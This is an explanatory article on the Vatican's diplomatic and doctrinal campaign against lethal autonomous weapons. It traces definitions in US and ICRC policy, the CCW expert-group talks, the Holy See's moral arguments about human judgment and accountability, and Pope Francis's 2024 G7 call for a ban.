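# Pope Francis and the Vatican's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons

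## Autonomous weapons, the Holy See and the Geneva treaty talks

On June 14, 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, when its leaders met in southern Italy, according to AP's *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* (2024). In his speech, *An exciting and fearsome tool*, Francis (2024) spoke mostly about artificial intelligence in general, but he also asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The pope cannot order governments to stop building such weapons, but he heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which conducts diplomacy and joins treaties in its own name. Since 2013 its diplomats have argued in United Nations weapons talks in Geneva that no machine should decide to kill a human being. A Vatican doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova*, restated this position in January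 2025, and Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis that May, has continued to argue for it.

How far the campaign can reach depends a good deal on what the word "autonomous" covers, and governments have never agreed on that.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The best-known definition is American. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets Pentagon policy, an autonomous weapon is one that, after somebody has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force on it. The wording goes back to 2012, except that the 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change is smaller than it looks, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. A supervisor who can call off the attack does not take a weapon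 out of the category: if the machine can pick a target and fire without asking, it is autonomous, whether or not somebody is watching. (In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. The definition given here is the one of January 2023.)

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way but puts more emphasis on how the strike comes about. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a weapon that a person switches on and that then fires when its sensors detect something matching a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of tank. The person does not choose the particular target and probably does not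 know when or where the strike will fall. Such a weapon does not need AI. The ICRC considers a landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, whereas the Pentagon directive excludes mines.

Such weapons are not new. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) treats it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The article also describes the Russian V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use onboard AI to find, choose and attack a target without a radio link. The description of it as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, a party to the war, so claims about how much the V2U chooses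 for itself call for some caution. According to the ICRC, the autonomous weapons in service are typically used against incoming missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human operator who can step in.

People often confuse remotely piloted drones with autonomous weapons, but people fly these drones, perhaps from another continent, and decide when to fire. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked largely this way, with an operator piloting the munition until its final dive. The dive does not make it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person has already selected the target. Under the directive, weapons that home in by themselves on targets an operator has picked are "semi-autonomous".

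Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. The Maven Smart System, which the US military was using in 2026, combines satellite images, drone video and other data and marks possible targets on a screen, but does not fire weapons. The ICRC treats these "decision support systems" as a separate subject. That is reasonable as a definition, but it leaves a gap. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions after a few seconds each is barely making a decision, yet a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to the practice.

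The boundaries are also less clear in practice than in written definitions. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters without any data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The American company Anduril sells two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, though its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. Just Security observes that whether a weapon is autonomous is partly a choice by the people who field it. This is a problem for anyone drafting a treaty, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its owner has switched off the approval step.

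American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that US diplomats have defended as deliberately flexible. Most new autonomous systems must also pass a review by three senior officials before development and another before fielding. The United States is moving toward more autonomous weapons. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September 2026 for a new combatant command, the military's twelfth.

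### Two rules that autonomy strains

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, whatever their cause, and applies to all weapons, autonomous or not. Two of its rules come up throughout the debate.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on a truck carrying soldiers to the front, but not on the same model of truck carrying refugees.

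Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. For example, an army may not destroy an apartment block full of people to kill one sniper on the roof.

Both rules require a judgment about a particular attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment before knowing which attack it will be. The ICRC reasons that because the law binds people, not machines, the commander who activates the weapon must answer for every strike it might make, and so must be satisfied in advance that all the possible strikes would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. This is feasible if, for example, the weapon attacks only warships, for an hour, in empty water. It is much harder in a city, where the number of civilians near a target changes with the street and the time of day. It is hardest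 when the targets are people, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it to a sensor, and the law protects the first from the moment of surrender. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose behavior the user cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

Not every government accepts the inference. The United States argued in the Geneva talks in 2018 that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and the ICRC concedes that states disagree about how much existing law already requires. The two positions are partly compatible, because a machine might well be better than a frightened gunner at hitting what it was built to recognize and still be bad at telling when a lawful target has stopped being one. The ICRC's case seems strong for weapons aimed at people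 and much weaker for a missile that homes in on radars.

### The convention and its expert group

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The main text holds only general provisions, as the Disarmament and Security Centre explains, and the bans and restrictions are in attached protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, but may decline the others. The parties can respond to a new weapon by adding a protocol instead of creating a new treaty.

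The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so in practice a single state can block any decision, even one to open negotiations. This makes new rules hard to agree, but any protocol that is adopted has at least the acquiescence of the countries that make the weapons. The history of landmine rules illustrates both effects. In 1996 the parties tightened the CCW's rules on mines, but most of the world's governments thought the result too weak. They went outside the convention and in 1997 agreed a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines outright. Mine casualties fell steeply, but several large military powers never joined.

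Campaigners like to cite the success of Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The treaty record in vLex's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* shows that the parties adopted it on October 13, 1995 and that it entered into force on July 30, 1998. The ICRC thinks the ban has worked so well because no army had yet fielded such a weapon, so no state had to give up anything it was already using. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they already exist, and one of them, the Harpy, is more than thirty years old. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the Protocol IV precedent.

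The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* records a first call that year on states to consider what the weapons would do to people. In November the CCW's parties gave their chairperson a mandate to convene a meeting of experts, for discussion only. Informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats. In 2019 it affirmed that "human judgement is essential" if the use of these weapons is to comply with the law. It did not settle how much judgment is needed, by whom, or at what point. Those questions underlie the contested phrase "meaningful human control", which concerns how far people must understand,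 supervise and be able to stop a weapon's use of force.

By 2023 some people outside the talks had lost patience. In July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the target for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, unlike a political declaration. On October 5 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating one by then. The ICRC argued again in a submission to Guterres the following year that, without new rules, the way armies build and use the weapons may erode existing protections. The joint appeal had no legal force, but it set a deadline in the same year as the CCW's next Review Conference, the periodic meeting at which the parties can decide to negotiate new rules. In November 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument", without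 saying whether the instrument would be binding.

### The Holy See's seat at the table

The Holy See takes part in these talks as a government, distinct from Vatican City State. A 1929 treaty with Italy created Vatican City State, a territory of less than half a square kilometer, so that the pope would not live under another state's authority. The Holy See is far older, and its standing in international law does not come from the territory. It continued to exchange ambassadors between 1870 and 1929, when the popes governed no country. Vatican City State's *Accession to international conventions* lists the two separately as having joined treaties, including the Geneva Conventions and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Sometimes the Holy See also answers for the territory when it joins a treaty. In its declaration to the *CRC Optional Protocol (Armed Conflict)*, a treaty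 on child soldiers, it stated that the Swiss Guard takes only volunteers, aged 19 or over.

The Holy See is a full party to the CCW. The Monitor, a research project that tracks landmine policy, lists it as party to the convention and to the amended protocol on mines. The Holy See accepted an amendment extending the CCW to civil wars on December 9, 2002, according to *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, from the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. It therefore sits in the expert group and at Review Conferences on the same formal terms as the United States or Russia, and under the consensus rule it could block a decision. That power is of little use to a delegation that wants new law, since the rule favors states that are content with the existing law.

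In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, the Holy See has been a permanent observer since 1964. It has never sought membership, and in the 1929 Lateran Treaty it undertook to stay out of the worldly rivalries of states. Under a 2004 General Assembly resolution, it may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate documents, but it may not vote or put forward candidates. It could therefore argue for the Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons but not vote for them. Its envoy in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, whom Independent Catholic News (2025) reported defending the landmine treaty, has the title Permanent Observer to the UN, though in the CCW he speaks for a full party. At the G7, the pope was a guest of the Italian hosts and had no formal standing.

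### How much the texts bind Catholics

The other audience is the Church's own members, more than a billion people, including soldiers, engineers and ministers of defense. For them, the type of document a statement appears in matters a good deal. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe a "religious submission" of mind and will to the pope's teaching even when he does not claim to speak infallibly. It also taught that they should judge how much weight he means a teaching to carry from the type of document, his manner of speaking and how often he repeats the point.

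By that standard, a diplomatic statement in Geneva ranks lowest, because it sets out the Holy See's position in a negotiation and Catholics can disagree with it without sinning. A papal speech, such as the one to the G7, ranks higher because the pope gives it himself, though an address to politicians carries limited doctrinal weight. A doctrinal note like *Antiqua et Nova* ranks above a speech. Two Vatican departments wrote that text, including the one responsible for doctrine, and Francis approved it, which gives it a share in his ordinary teaching authority. The order of these two is debatable, since the speech is the pope's own act and the note is his officials', but the note is meant to teach and the speech mainly to persuade. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope, ranks highest of the four. Popes have addressed weapons in encyclicals before, as when John XXIII called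 for a ban on nuclear arms in *Pacem in Terris* in 1963.

Even in an encyclical, not every statement binds Catholics equally. A moral principle carries more authority than a judgment about how to apply it, because the judgment depends on facts that the pope may have wrong. A Catholic defense minister could accept that no machine should choose whom to kill and still think a new CCW protocol is the wrong way to prevent that.

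## The moral argument against machines that choose whom to kill

Before any pope taught that no machine should choose whom to kill, the Holy See's diplomats were already arguing it. They made the case in Geneva between 2013 and 2016, in short speeches and two longer working papers, most of which appear in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's 2017 collection *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. The foundation's director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, noted there that Catholic social teaching had not yet dealt with such weapons, so the diplomats had to work from general principles.

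On May 13, 2014, at the first informal meeting of experts, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, argued that machines programmed to obey the laws of war could not replace people in decisions over life and death. An "ethical governor", software that vetoes unlawful attacks, might one day apply the rules of distinction and proportionality correctly. But this, "even if possible, is not sufficient", according to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*, because no human being would have taken a meaningful part in the decision.

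Tomasi also made the more familiar claim that machines cannot obey those laws, because doing so requires human qualities they lack. The distinction between the two claims matters because, as the legal scholar Mauri points out in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an objection based on the limits of today's technology no longer applies once the technology improves. About thirty states were calling for a ban by 2019, and Mauri counts the Holy See among the few that asked whether it is permissible to remove people from the decision at all, even if the machine works perfectly.

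The diplomats never set out their case as a formal argument. Pieced together from the four years of texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war must be able to judge the particular case, answer for the decision, and be moved by the victim's suffering.
2. No machine can do these things, however well it performs.
3. When a lethal weapon escapes people's effective control, the machine in effect makes the decision.
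4. So nobody should build or use a lethal weapon that may escape such control.

Most of the argument is meant to show that machines cannot do these things. The earliest speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013), was mainly about remotely piloted drones. It said little more than that a person has an innate capacity to tell right from wrong, whereas an automated system relies on its programming. The working paper of April 2015 gives fuller reasons.

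### What a machine lacks

One of these reasons concerns prudence, which in Aristotle and Aquinas is the virtue of applying general principles well to a particular case. An officer needs it to work out what a rule is for and which features of the people and the place are relevant to it. In the 2015 paper the diplomats compared this to the work of a judge, who has to classify facts, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between rules and give vague terms a meaning, none of which formal logic does for the judge. A year later they identified proportionality as the hardest case. Even if a machine could tell soldiers from civilians, they argued, it could not weigh military gain against civilian deaths, because nobody can put numbers on either.

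Sometimes a person must break a rule to serve its purpose, and the diplomats asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. For example, sentries might have orders to fire on any car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, because it could carry a bomb. A sentry who sees the driver slumped over the wheel and children in the back can serve the purpose of the order by holding fire.

The argument from intention relies on the rule of double effect, which Catholic moralists apply to acts with both good and bad consequences. In its usual form, the rule permits such an act if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is great enough to justify the bad. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, foreseeing that some neighbors will die, may satisfy the rule, but not if he drops the bomb in order to kill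 them, even if the number of deaths is the same. The diplomats argued that a machine has no intentions of the relevant kind. This is true, but an artillery shell has none either, and that is not a moral problem because the gunner has them. The objection works only if the person who launched the weapon knew too little about the eventual attack to weigh its good and bad effects, in which case it is the same as the argument from prudence.

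The diplomats also argued from empathy. They drew on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens the conscience, and they compared armed machines to psychopaths. They thought software that detected distress and imitated sympathy would not help, because empathy means sharing the other's burden. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, gives an example of such an encounter in his essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War". He had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands, but did not fire, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile would not have spared him for that reason.

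No law required Orwell to spare him either, and Mauri concludes that the appeal to mercy has moral force at best. The Holy See later looked for a legal basis in the Martens Clause, a sentence that appears in several treaties on war, including in the preamble to the CCW. Where no specific rule applies, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Holy See's diplomats alluded to the clause in April 2018 and named it that August. Lawyers dispute how much the clause can forbid by itself.

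The empathy argument has two other weaknesses. In 2014 Tomasi appealed to studies showing that people are averse to killing, but he named none. In the most famous, the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that most riflemen in the Second World War never fired. Later historians could not substantiate the interviews behind his claim. The argument may also count against bombing and artillery, since their crews rarely see the faces of the people they kill. The Holy See partly accepts this implication, because Tomasi made similar complaints about drones in 2013. The best answer is probably that a distant gunner can still learn something that makes him refuse to fire.

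The diplomats' last reason was that autonomous weapons make it harder to assign blame. If a person controls a weapon that kills civilians by mistake, everyone knows whom to question. After an autonomous attack, the authorities can point to a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. The diplomats feared this would make such weapons attractive to leaders, who would order killings more readily if they expected to escape blame.

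### What the Holy See wanted to ban

For these reasons, the 2015 paper would prohibit lethal weapons that could escape effective human control. It does not target autonomy as such, a point Tomasi also made in his speech that April, which Vatican Radio published. The proposed ban is narrower than the slogan "ban killer robots" because it would allow autonomous weapons that stay under effective control, but broader because it would cover automatic weapons too simple to count as autonomous if their users could lose control of them. The diplomats also used "autonomous" in a narrower sense than the Pentagon does, for a weapon that can adopt behavior its user neither foresaw nor prescribed. A weapon that is autonomous in this sense always falls under the ban, because by definition it can escape control.

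They argued that people would lose sight of who is responsible, that war would become even less humane, and that political leaders, unable to keep up with their machines, would end up deciding nothing. The last argument deserves more attention than it gets because it would apply even if every attack were lawful.

The phrase "possible loss" sets a demanding standard that, taken literally, would forbid most weapons that contain a computer. The diplomats wanted an assurance that the weapon would never do anything its user had ruled out, and observed that theoretical limits on algorithms make an absolute guarantee impossible. The mathematics is sound but proves less than they thought. No single method can establish, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing, but engineers can often establish this for one simple program.

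The working paper of April 2016 is more practical. In it the diplomats described control in terms of three variables:

- Supervision: how closely and for how long people oversee the weapon, and whether they can switch off its autonomous mode at any time.
- Predictability: whether the user knows the full range of things the weapon might do, even without knowing which it will do at a given moment.
- Environment: whether the user knows the boundaries of the area, the people and objects in it, and the events likely to happen there.

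The diplomats call human control "significant" when a weapon does well on all three. The test also applies to machines that aren't weapons. For example, they imagined an unarmed repair robot that can reprogram itself and is loose in a nuclear power plant, where its behavior is unclear even though the boundaries are clear.

The following illustration applies the variables to two invented cases.

| | Ship's missile defense in a cleared zone | Munition hunting people in a city |
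|---|---|---|
| Supervision | An officer watches and can switch it off, but may have only seconds | None once the radio link fails |
| Predictability | High: it fires only at fast objects on a course for the ship | Low: it must tell fighters from everyone else, including fighters who surrender |
| Environment | Open water, with no other ships or aircraft | Streets, homes and crowds that change by the hour |

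The munition fails every test. The ship's system nearly passes, but a person has only seconds to use the veto, and Mauri reads the Holy See's position as excluding supervised weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Applied strictly, that reading would rule out many missile defenses. Much also depends on whether the zone is really clear. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

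### Robots without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who designed an ethical governor with US Army funding, thinks this argument is too kind to soldiers. In the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and again at the Geneva meeting of 2014, Arkin argued that robots could eventually commit fewer war crimes than people do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It does not avenge dead comrades, and it need not misread evidence to fit its expectations, as frightened people do. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, convinced that they were under attack, mistook an Iranian airliner for a diving fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's computers showed it climbing. Arkin also cited an army survey in which about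 one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. Robots would only have to behave better than that, not perfectly. Arkin accepted that they were not ready and preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban.

The 2015 paper replies to this objection without mentioning Arkin. The diplomats granted that fear and vengeance drive combatants to terrible abuses, but answered that officers and soldiers seriously trained in the law and in human values can do much to make war less barbaric. They said this could be demonstrated but did not do so. They compared the best soldiers with machines, whereas Arkin compares ordinary soldiers with machines that work as designed. A government could learn little from either comparison about its own army and the robots it could actually buy.

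Two other objections to Arkin's argument are stronger. Many of the worst crimes in war are policy, carried out on orders by people who are neither frightened nor angry. Some soldiers refuse such orders, but a robot would carry them out if its owner had removed the governor. The benefits Arkin claims also do not require autonomy. An army could fit the governor to weapons that people fire, so that an attack goes ahead only if a person chooses to fire and the software permits it. This fails when the enemy jams the radio link or an attack comes too fast for a person to respond, which are the situations where armies most want autonomy.

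This does not answer the hardest version of the objection. If Arkin is right and the machines kill fewer civilians, Tomasi's 2014 position would still forbid them, and some people would die who might have lived. The Geneva texts from these years contain no explanation of why requiring a human decision would justify those deaths. The answer would have to be that killing somebody without anyone having judged the case is wrong in itself. Many people share that intuition, but it is less clear that civilians under fire would.

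### Does it matter that machines only calculate?

The most outdated part of the case is its picture of a machine as something that executes rules. In 2016 the diplomats held that even a machine able to reprogram itself "would still follow the rules". But nobody writes the rules by which a large language model answers a question, since the model learns from enormous amounts of text, including court judgments and military manuals. In 2026 such systems can read an order, explain its purpose, spot a case that its drafters overlooked and recommend an exception. That covers much of what the 2015 paper treated as impossible for machines. They do all this by calculation, but that does not settle how much calculation can achieve. Skill at legal analysis is only weak evidence that they could do the same from a drone's camera while an enemy tries to fool them.

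The Holy See's defenders can find a stronger argument in Aristotle, who distinguished prudence from cleverness. Cleverness is the ability to find effective means to any end, while prudence also requires caring about the right ends. A machine could therefore give the right answer every time and still lack prudence, because nothing matters to it. Vatican diplomats moved toward this argument in a 2017 statement, quoted by Mauri, that to a machine a human person is "only a datum". No advance in capability can refute the argument, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs, but for the same reason it will not persuade a general who judges weapons by their results.

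Other premises do not depend on how well machines reason. A court cannot punish a machine. A government that lets fast systems set the pace of a war has given up a political decision. Better reasoning may even make the demand for control more urgent, because a system flexible enough to depart from its instructions for good reasons can also depart from them for bad ones. A weapon with something like prudence would probably be less predictable than a simple one.

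### Whether the commander can answer for the machine

In 2014 Tomasi warned of an "accountability vacuum" that would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. The Holy See's 2015 paper is more careful, leaving final responsibility with the authority that sent the machine into action and citing the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The Holy See thus gives the obvious reply to Tomasi, that the commander is responsible for the weapon.

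"Vacuum" is too strong a word, because the law already assigns some responsibility. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will strike civilians unlawfully commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented, helps less, because a machine cannot form a criminal intention and so commits no crime for which the commander could be liable. The difficult case is a commander who takes reasonable care but whose weapon kills a family anyway. Usually nobody is then guilty of a crime, but the same is true when a gunner makes an honest mistake, and in either case the state may still owe compensation.

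A treaty could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, but this would mean punishing them for bad luck when they could not have foreseen the attack. Arkin's design included a "responsibility advisor", which required the operator to accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. Accepting responsibility does not help the operator foresee what the weapon will do, however. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and prevent, so holding the commander responsible closes the gap for the ship's missile defense but not for the munition in the city.

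Mauri describes a case in which an autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant in full accordance with the law, so no question of liability arises. The Holy See would still object, because nobody decided that this particular person should die.

### The quarrel over just war

Much of the vocabulary here comes from just war theory, the tradition going back to Augustine and Aquinas that sets out when a war can be justified and how to fight it. The 2015 paper sorts its legal points under the theory's headings of going to war, conduct in war, and the peace afterward. The diplomats were still wary of the theory, remarking that people had used it to justify immoral conflicts.

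In May 2026 Leo XIV went further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). It calls just war theory "now outdated", as quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, but still allows self-defense "in the strictest sense". American officials, including Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had repeatedly invoked the theory to defend the war in Iran, according to Crux's *Leo in new AI text condemns culture of power that fuels war* (2026). On November 17 Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, told an audience in Sofia that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026), which relied on Vatican News.

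Senior churchmen disagree about this. Days before Czerny spoke, InfoVaticana reported that Paul Gallagher, who runs the Holy See's relations with other states, was defending just war doctrine against a "dangerous pacifism". The sentence was among the most closely watched topics when 178 cardinals met in June. Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* includes a reminder that the theory "was meant to be a constraint on war". Cardinal Robert McElroy welcomed the theory's decline in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*.

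The case against autonomous weapons requires only part of just war theory. It assumes that some killing in war is permissible, since otherwise it would hardly matter who or what chose the victim, and the right to self-defense justifies that assumption. Moralists derive the principle of double effect from a passage in Aquinas that is itself about self-defense. Distinction and proportionality bind states in law, whatever theologians conclude, and Czerny himself insisted in Sofia on distinguishing civilians from combatants. According to Catholic Moral Theology, the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser have observed that the encyclical itself relies on just war criteria.

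The Holy See may still lose diplomatic influence, because many military officers learn their ethics in just war terms and may listen less to a Church that calls those terms outdated. It avoided the subject in its working paper for the Geneva conference that same week. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See based its case on international humanitarian law and held that distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues, which is a newer form of the argument from prudence.

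## What Francis asked for and how the demand changed

Vatican diplomats had been arguing against lethal autonomous weapons for seven years when Francis raised the issue at the UN General Assembly, in a video address on September 25, 2020. He warned that the weapons "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". The warning was only part of a sentence in a passage lamenting the decline of cooperation between states, and he did not ask for a ban.

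His diplomats wanted more than that. In August 2021 they told the expert group in Geneva that swarms of small "kamikaze" drones would put civilians in cities at high risk, as Catholic Review (2021) reported. Without direct supervision, the drones might attack the wrong targets because training on too few examples had biased them. Software trained to recognize fighters from pictures of young men carrying rifles might, for instance, mistake a young man carrying a shovel for one. In December, when the CCW held its Sixth Review Conference, the diplomats regretted the expert group's minimal progress and called for a legally binding instrument, as Zengarini (2021) reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*.

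They also gave that conference a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Archbishop Balestrero was still citing it in 2024, according to the text in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024). In 2021 the Holy See also proposed an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise the development of such systems, according to InfoVaticana. The closest existing model is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. AI would be much harder to inspect, because target-recognition software fits on a chip inside a drone and an army can replace it overnight, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is large and needs rare equipment.

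Francis returned to the subject in his message on AI for the World Day of Peace of January 1, 2024. He wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects and that weapons need "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He also urged states to adopt "a binding international treaty", though it would cover AI in general. Francis had until then followed his diplomats' lead, but now they began to quote him. That March, Balestrero repeated the point about moral responsibility to the expert group and asked it to give priority to "prohibition and regulation", according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The word "regulation" implied that some autonomous weapons would remain legal.

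### The address to the G7

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, invited Francis to the summit, as Igwe noted in Trinitas News. The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) gives the day's program and the full address. Francis spoke in the afternoon and had private meetings planned with ten leaders, including the presidents of the United States, Ukraine and Turkey. Speakers had limited time, so he read only part of his five-page address, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2024). The whole text went into the official record.

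Most of the address is not about war. Its central idea is a distinction between choosing and deciding. Francis argued that a machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which takes practical judgment and *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for prudence. The argument is therefore close to the one the diplomats made in 2015, but it has held up better because its mention of statistics covers machines that learn from data as well as those that follow written rules.

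Suppose a drone's software rates a figure in the street as 94 percent likely to be a fighter and attacks because the threshold is 90. In Francis's terms, the drone has made a choice. A decision would require somebody to ask whether this man needs to die at all, or whether 90 percent is good enough next to a school. A defender of the weapon could reply that an officer made the decision by setting the threshold. Francis insisted in the address that people must keep the power to decide even in "dramatic and urgent" situations, but he did not explain whether deciding in advance, for a whole class of targets, is enough.

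Francis illustrated the danger with software that advises judges on whether to let a prisoner serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will offend again, using data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Even an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. Francis argued that people change and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. The judge still signs the order, but in practice the machine may have had "the last word". Francis did not apply this example to weapons, but an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list is in much the same position as the judge.

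The text has three sentences on weapons. Francis called it urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said this would start from "an effective and concrete commitment to introduce ever greater and proper human control", and concluded that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Francis asked governments to ban the use of these weapons but only to reconsider their development, so a country could build and store thousands of them without violating the ban. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention also prohibits development, production and stockpiling. Francis did not define the weapons, mention the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or repeat his request for a treaty. He told the leaders that it was up to politics to create the conditions for good use of AI.

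His proposed route to the ban is also puzzling, because he asked for "ever greater" control, which is a matter of degree, but his phrase "no machine should ever" allows no exceptions. He probably meant that armies should start restoring human control at once while states work toward prohibiting any weapons that remain outside it. That is a reasonable plan, but someone would have to judge when control is sufficient.

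His last sentence covers fewer weapons than the ban. A naval system that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, can be fully autonomous without choosing to kill anyone. If that sentence states the principle, it rules out machines that select people as targets but does not apply to many other autonomous weapons. The Holy See's diplomats reached a similar position two years later.

### From the summit to a doctrinal note

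In July 2024 Francis repeated the three sentences in a message to a conference on AI ethics in Hiroshima, a city that an atomic bomb had destroyed. At the conference, leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles that he had also praised at the G7. His demand had not changed, but he was now asking other faiths to press it with him.

Balestrero opened his statement to the expert group in Geneva that August with the same sentences, according to the text in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2024), and called concrete results a matter of "utmost urgency". He asked for a binding instrument and, until states had agreed on one, a moratorium on development as well as use. Francis had not gone that far at the G7. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports that Balestrero also objected to countries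 testing new arms on real battlefields.

In the Holy See's statement, Balestrero welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique". The phrase comes from the French version of the Martens Clause, so he was suggesting that public unease about these weapons already has some legal force. However, a conference of diplomats and campaigners is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

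In another statement that autumn, the Holy See backed Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that "function without human control or oversight". Guterres had added a second condition, that the weapons cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, but the Holy See's quotation does not include it. Without that condition, the ban would cover an uncontrolled weapon even if all its attacks were lawful. This wider ban fits the position Tomasi took in 2014.

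The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) put the demand in a doctrinal text. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, the heads of the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, signed it with their deputies. Francis approved the note on January 14, 2025, and ordered its publication. Six of its 117 paragraphs (98 to 103) concern war.

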